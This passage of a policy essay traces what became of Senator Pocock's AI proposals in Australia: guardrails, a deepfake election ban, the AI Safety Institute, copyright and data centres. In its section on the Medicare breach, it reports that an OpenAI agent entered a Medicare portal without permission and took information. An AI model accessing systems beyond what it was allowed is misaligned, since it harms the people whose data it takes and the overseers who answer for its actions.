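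He also complained that the government had not acted on the interim report's recommendation to review deepfake laws, although the report was less than seven weeks old and the committee had allowed until the election after next for the resulting legislation. Pocock had thought that timetable too slow from the start, so his real disagreement was with the committee's deadline.

### The Greens and the Coalition on the final report

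The Greens were more concerned with the breadth of the recommendations than with their speed. Shoebridge found it "a little disappointing" that the committee had not proposed an overall AI strategy. He thought the focus on high-risk uses left out many everyday ones that also carried some risk. The Australian Greens asked the government to start consulting on a national strategy, a slower first step than Pocock's immediate bill. They also proposed:

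- guidance to stop companies from using old contracts to claim a performer's voice or likeness for AI;
- a rule that government may automate decisions without human intervention only where this leaves the people affected better off;
- a plan for the environmental effects of AI, including standards for data centres and reporting on their energy and water use.

The Greens still wanted quick action on elections. They argued that the American campaign foreshadowed problems for Australia and that parliament must not "stand still", according to AdNews' *Artificial Intelligence*. Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds concluded that AI disinformation was unlikely to be an imminent danger in Australia, since the committee had found little of it in the American election. Pocock did not respond to this finding in his comments, although it was the best new evidence against acting as urgently as he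 wanted. One election is not conclusive, but it did weaken the case for a ban as broad as his.

McGrath and Reynolds now opposed the voluntary codes they had been willing to consider in October. They argued that the codes would need a clear definition of AI, and that the definition in the final report was wide enough to include predictive text and image adjustment. If the law required a label on all such material, campaigners would label everything to be safe and voters would learn nothing from the labels. This objection is stronger against Pocock's ban than against labelling. A needless label would do a candidate very little harm, but under a ban the candidate would have to avoid ordinary office software or risk breaking the law.

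They called a separate AI Act "a last resort", for gaps that amendments to existing laws could not fill. They feared that it would hold back businesses when productivity was barely growing, and cited industry groups that wanted the government to use current privacy, consumer and company law first. They also thought that sufficiently robust principles would make a list of high-risk uses redundant. A list may not widen what the law covers, but it would save businesses from working out whether the principles applied to them.

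McGrath and Reynolds were cautious about new laws, but they called the government's "complete inaction" on AI "a disgrace". They shared Pocock's impatience but wanted to amend existing laws first, while he wanted a separate law. Pocock did not reply to their argument in detail. He relied on the committee's reasons for a separate law and focused on when it should come.

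## What has become of his proposals?

By December 2026, the government had met one of Pocock's four final recommendations by funding an AI safety institute. It had promised binding rules for the most advanced AI models but had not yet brought a bill to parliament. Campaigners could still use AI in election material, and the copyright bill that Pocock had called urgent had not appeared.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources coordinated the government's formal reply of April 2026. It sorted the recommendations into seven themes and described the government's policies under each, without accepting or rejecting recommendations individually. It put Pocock's proposals for guardrails and a safety centre under the same heading as ten of the committee's own recommendations. The department listed all four recommendations from his comments on the final report but none of the four from his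 comments on the interim report, so his proposal that political parties should disclose how they collect and use personal data got no direct answer.

### Mandatory guardrails

Pocock had asked for a guardrails bill in the next sitting period, which would have meant early 2025. The government did not introduce one before the election that May. Labor won, and on 2 December 2025 it published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws instead, including those on privacy, online safety, consumer protection, discrimination and workplace safety.

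The government's reasons, given in its April response, were that Australia already had strong protections against many of the risks and that regulation had to keep pace with a fast-moving technology. It also wanted to align Australian rules with international ones to reduce "regulatory friction" and support innovation. The committee, by contrast, had seen the speed of change as a reason for a single law.

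This differed sharply from the government's position in January 2024, when it had found that existing laws did not deal adequately with AI. Its new position was closer to the dissent of McGrath and Reynolds, who had also put existing laws first, than to the report of the committee's Labor chair.

A job applicant might miss out on an interview because an employer's software ranked her near the bottom. Discrimination law protects her if the software marks women down, but she would first have to find out that it does. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they substantially automate and what kinds of personal information they use. The applicant could then learn that the employer used such software, but not why it ranked her as it did. In April the government was still considering a right to ask for an explanation.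 The guardrails would have gone further by requiring the employer to manage the software's risks and give her a way to challenge the result.

The government did fill some gaps. In August 2024 it amended the criminal law to make clear that the ban on sharing sexually explicit material without consent covers AI-made images. It has also promised a "digital duty of care", which would require technology companies to have systems for preventing a range of online harms.

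### The Medicare breach and a new regulator

The government's approach changed again in the second half of 2026. In July, *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) reported that the government would set up an Office of AI and a set of Australian Standards for AI. In September, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, told the government that one of its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had entered a Medicare web portal without permission on 18 June.

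ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the agent had taken information from a public-facing statistics portal, and that this information has since become public. Albanese accepted that the direct consequences were minor but told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken too long to report the breach. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response.

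On 10 November, Albanese announced that the government would legislate safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, with a regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists independent model evaluation, security controls and rapid incident reporting among the duties. Companies would also have to report "misaligned behaviour", where a model acts against its developers' intentions. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that they would have to keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

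The new plan overlaps with only part of what the government had proposed in 2024.

| Subject | 2024 guardrails | November 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including advanced general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Risk | A risk management process | Companies identify and manage serious risks |
| Security | Protection of systems, and checks on the quality and origin of data | Security controls at every stage of development and deployment |
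| Testing | Tests before release, monitoring afterwards and a conformity assessment | Independent evaluation of models |
| Incidents | No separate guardrail | Rapid notice to the government |
| People affected by AI | Notice that AI is in use, and a way to challenge its results | Nothing among the reported duties |

The new plan covers the most advanced models but not high-risk uses. If the employer's ranking software ran on a frontier model, the new law would impose duties on the company that built the model, but probably not on the employer. If the software used an older or simpler model, the law might not cover it at all, even if it treated many applicants unfairly. Pocock had asked for legislation on AI "in high-risk settings", and the plan still leaves out most of those settings.

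However, the government now proposes to go further on the most advanced models than it did in 2024. None of the ten guardrails specifically covered reporting incidents to the government. Ministers also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare incident, including some on criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one suggestion, a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

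Such an offence could matter in a case like the Medicare breach, where it is unclear whether anyone broke the law. Prosecutors could look at the company's precautions instead of trying to attribute the agent's actions to a person. But the review recommended only that agencies "consider options" for reforming the criminal law, so the government did not commit to creating the offence when it accepted the recommendations.

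The government has not said how large the penalties would be. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills 2026) puts the legislation in early 2027, two years after the sitting period in which Pocock wanted a bill. The government presented the regulator as a response to the OpenAI breach, not as a belated response to the 2024 committee.

### AI in election material

Pocock had wanted parliament to add a ban on AI to the government's Electoral Communications Bill and pass the bill before the 2025 election. Parliament did not add the ban, and the bill lapsed when the Governor-General dissolved the House of Representatives for the election. In its response a year later, the government said only that it had introduced the bill in 2024.

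The lapse also set back Pocock's campaign for truth in political advertising, because the bill would have banned people from authorising inaccurate and misleading election communications.

Australians therefore voted in May 2025 under the rules Rogers had described to the committee, which left many deepfakes legal. Afterwards, the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce, a group of federal agencies that deals with threats to elections, judged that AI had not interfered with the delivery of the election. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the taskforce also thought AI was unlikely to have affected Australians' trust in the results.

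The taskforce's assessment, as the government reported it, did not cover the deception of voters by fake recordings. Preventing such deception was the main reason for Pocock's proposed ban. A cloned voice could persuade thousands of people that a candidate had made a promise he never made, without disrupting the electoral roll, polling places or the count. Voters might trust the count and never learn that the recording was fake.

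Pocock had warned that Australia was "clearly underprepared", but the country held an election without the deepfake ban he proposed, and the taskforce found no serious damage of the kinds it assessed. This weakened his case for urgency. Anyone who wants to revive the ban would need evidence that deepfakes misled Australian voters about candidates or policies, and the taskforce's assessment contains no such evidence.

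The government put more effort into teaching voters to recognise false information. For the 2025 election, the electoral commission expanded its "Stop and Consider" campaign with advertisements directing people to advice on false claims about how the election worked. The government also promised a national media literacy strategy. The committee had wanted voluntary codes for the election. In December 2025, seven months after the vote, the National AI Centre published a guide for businesses on labelling AI-made content.

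When the government replied, a parliamentary committee on electoral matters was still examining the 2025 election, and ministers said they would consider changes to electoral law after the committee finished. Parliament could therefore still pass a law on political deepfakes by the 2028 election, as the 2024 interim report's timetable allowed, but it has already missed the earlier deadline Pocock wanted.

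### The AI Safety Institute

Pocock had more success with his request for a national AI safety centre. The government gave the Australian AI Safety Institute $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, an average of about $7.5 million a year, and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Pocock had wanted the money in the next federal budget, which came in March 2025. The government announced the institute that November, although the funding began in 2025–26, the year that budget covered.

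The institute's main tasks are:

- monitoring and testing frontier models for safety;
- giving ministers and regulators information that helps them keep laws and safety measures up to date;
- working with an international network of similar bodies to understand the risks and harms of AI.

These are close to what Good Ancestors proposed in 2024. The government also expects the institute to help set priorities for safety research. The institute is separate from the National AI Centre, as Sadler wanted, but both belong to the industry department, which is therefore responsible both for promoting AI and for checking its most advanced forms.

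The government stated that the institute "will not be a regulator", and Pocock had not asked for one. But unless the law requires developers to open their models to testing, an institute needs their cooperation to get access to anything they have not released. The November 2026 plan would require companies to allow independent assessments. Information Age reported that the institute would carry them out, while the new regulator would handle enforcement.

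The government had set the institute's funding at $29.8 million before it announced this extra work. Prins Ralson, the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to do such work would come from and how anyone would know they were capable. The institute will have to examine models built by some of the richest companies in the world, so the question applies to its pay and staffing as much as to its legal powers.

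### Copyright

Pocock had asked for a bill to strengthen and clarify copyright law, and for funding for a register and enforcement. In October 2025 the government instead ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would have let AI developers copy protected works for training without the owners' permission. This preserved creators' existing rights but did not strengthen them.

The Attorney-General's Department also consulted representatives of the creative, media and technology sectors on three subjects:

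- how licensing could give AI developers a fair and legal way to use copyrighted works;
- how copyright law applies to material that people make with AI;
- cheaper ways to enforce copyright, possibly including a small claims forum.

In April 2026 the government was still considering what it had been told. A small claims forum would meet part of Pocock's call for enforcement, because an illustrator with a modest claim can seldom afford a full court case. The work on AI-made material would clarify one part of the law. But the government did not mention a copyright register in its response, and it gave no date for a bill.

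Licensing was the hardest of the three subjects. Large media companies can negotiate with AI developers, and many have done so, but an individual author has little bargaining power. One commentator in Thomson Reuters' *On a collision course* thought the market was unlikely to work for all creators without government help. A possible remedy was a compulsory licence, which would let developers train on protected works without permission if they paid a collecting society. The society would share the money among its members. Authors might receive payments they could never have negotiated, but they could no longer refuse to let developers use their work.

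### The 2026 joint committee

The government's response to the 2024 committee was already nearly out of date when it was delivered. Later in 2026, a new committee with members from both houses, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, held its own inquiry. Labor MP Jo Briskey chaired it, with Liberal senator Jonno Duniam as co-chair. Pocock was again a member.

On 13 October the committee sent the prime minister an open letter with early advice. The committee urged the government to examine and change copyright settings so that Australian creators were paid for their work and kept control over it. It also called for more investment in AI infrastructure and closer oversight of government systems. Briskey said the members had reached consensus on the letter, though not all of them agreed with the overall approach.

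Pocock said that the prime minister's office had checked and marked up the letter before the committee sent it. AAP, the national news agency, saw the marked copy. Its story in The Queenslander, *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), reports that a senior adviser made several suggestions and wrote "fine" beside some passages. Pocock feared that the government was using the committee "to serve a political purpose" instead of allowing real scrutiny.

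Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently. Briskey praised the cooperation between government, opposition and crossbench, and said the work was about "getting above politics". In the remarks AAP quoted, neither disputed that an adviser had seen the draft. The marked copy supports Pocock on that point, but it does not show whether the committee changed anything as a result. The arrangement was odd, because the prime minister's staff were commenting on advice that the committee was about to give him.

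The committee's final report followed in November with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* mentions copyright payments and a new safety regulator, which Albanese had announced two weeks earlier. Pocock had only added comments in 2024, but this time he wrote a 69-page dissenting report.

CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia, quotes at length from Pocock's statement on the dissent. He accused Labor and the Coalition of putting the interests of foreign AI companies ahead of those of Australians. He said the committee had recommended too little on some important subjects and nothing on others. He distrusted large technology companies no less than in 2024, but he now criticised the two major parties just as much.

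Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, had become one of his main concerns. None of his four final recommendations in 2024 had mentioned them. He now wanted:

- a levy of 5 per cent on data centre revenue, so that a centre earning $100 million a year would pay $5 million even if it made no profit;
- a ban on gas as a primary source of power, and limits on diesel generators;
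- rules to ensure that data centres really added renewable energy to the grid;
- genuine consultation with local communities, and a continuing role for local councils;
- a pause on all approvals until the rules were in place.

He also wanted the rules to cover data centres that companies had already built or started building. The government had preferred voluntary principles, and in April it had boasted that Australia attracted US$6.7 billion in capital investment in data centres in 2024, the second-highest of any country. Pocock called such investment a "sugar hit" that could leave the public with higher power prices and more pressure on water supplies. He wanted a halt before the detailed rules were worked out, as he had with deepfakes in 2024.

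Pocock now opposed any change to copyright law. He wanted the government to enforce the protections creators already had and help them negotiate licences. This reversed his 2024 call for an urgent bill, though his aim both times was to protect creators. By 2026 he feared that the major parties would weaken creators' position to persuade American companies to train their models in Australia, and he warned against the country becoming "the copyright equivalent of the Cayman Islands".

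The committee also said it wanted creators to be paid and keep control, so the dispute is largely about whether changing the law would help them. Pocock's position protects their right to refuse, which a compulsory licence would take away. It offers less to authors who cannot afford to sue or who AI companies have no reason to negotiate with. Australian law is also difficult to enforce when a company has copied works and trained its model overseas.

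Pocock did allow for a future change if the government first consulted the public, studied the likely effects and obtained the consent of most rights holders. The last condition would be hard to meet because copyright arises automatically when someone creates a work, and Australia has no official register of owners. A government could not easily tell whom to ask or when it had a majority. The register that Pocock recommended in 2024 would have begun to address this problem.
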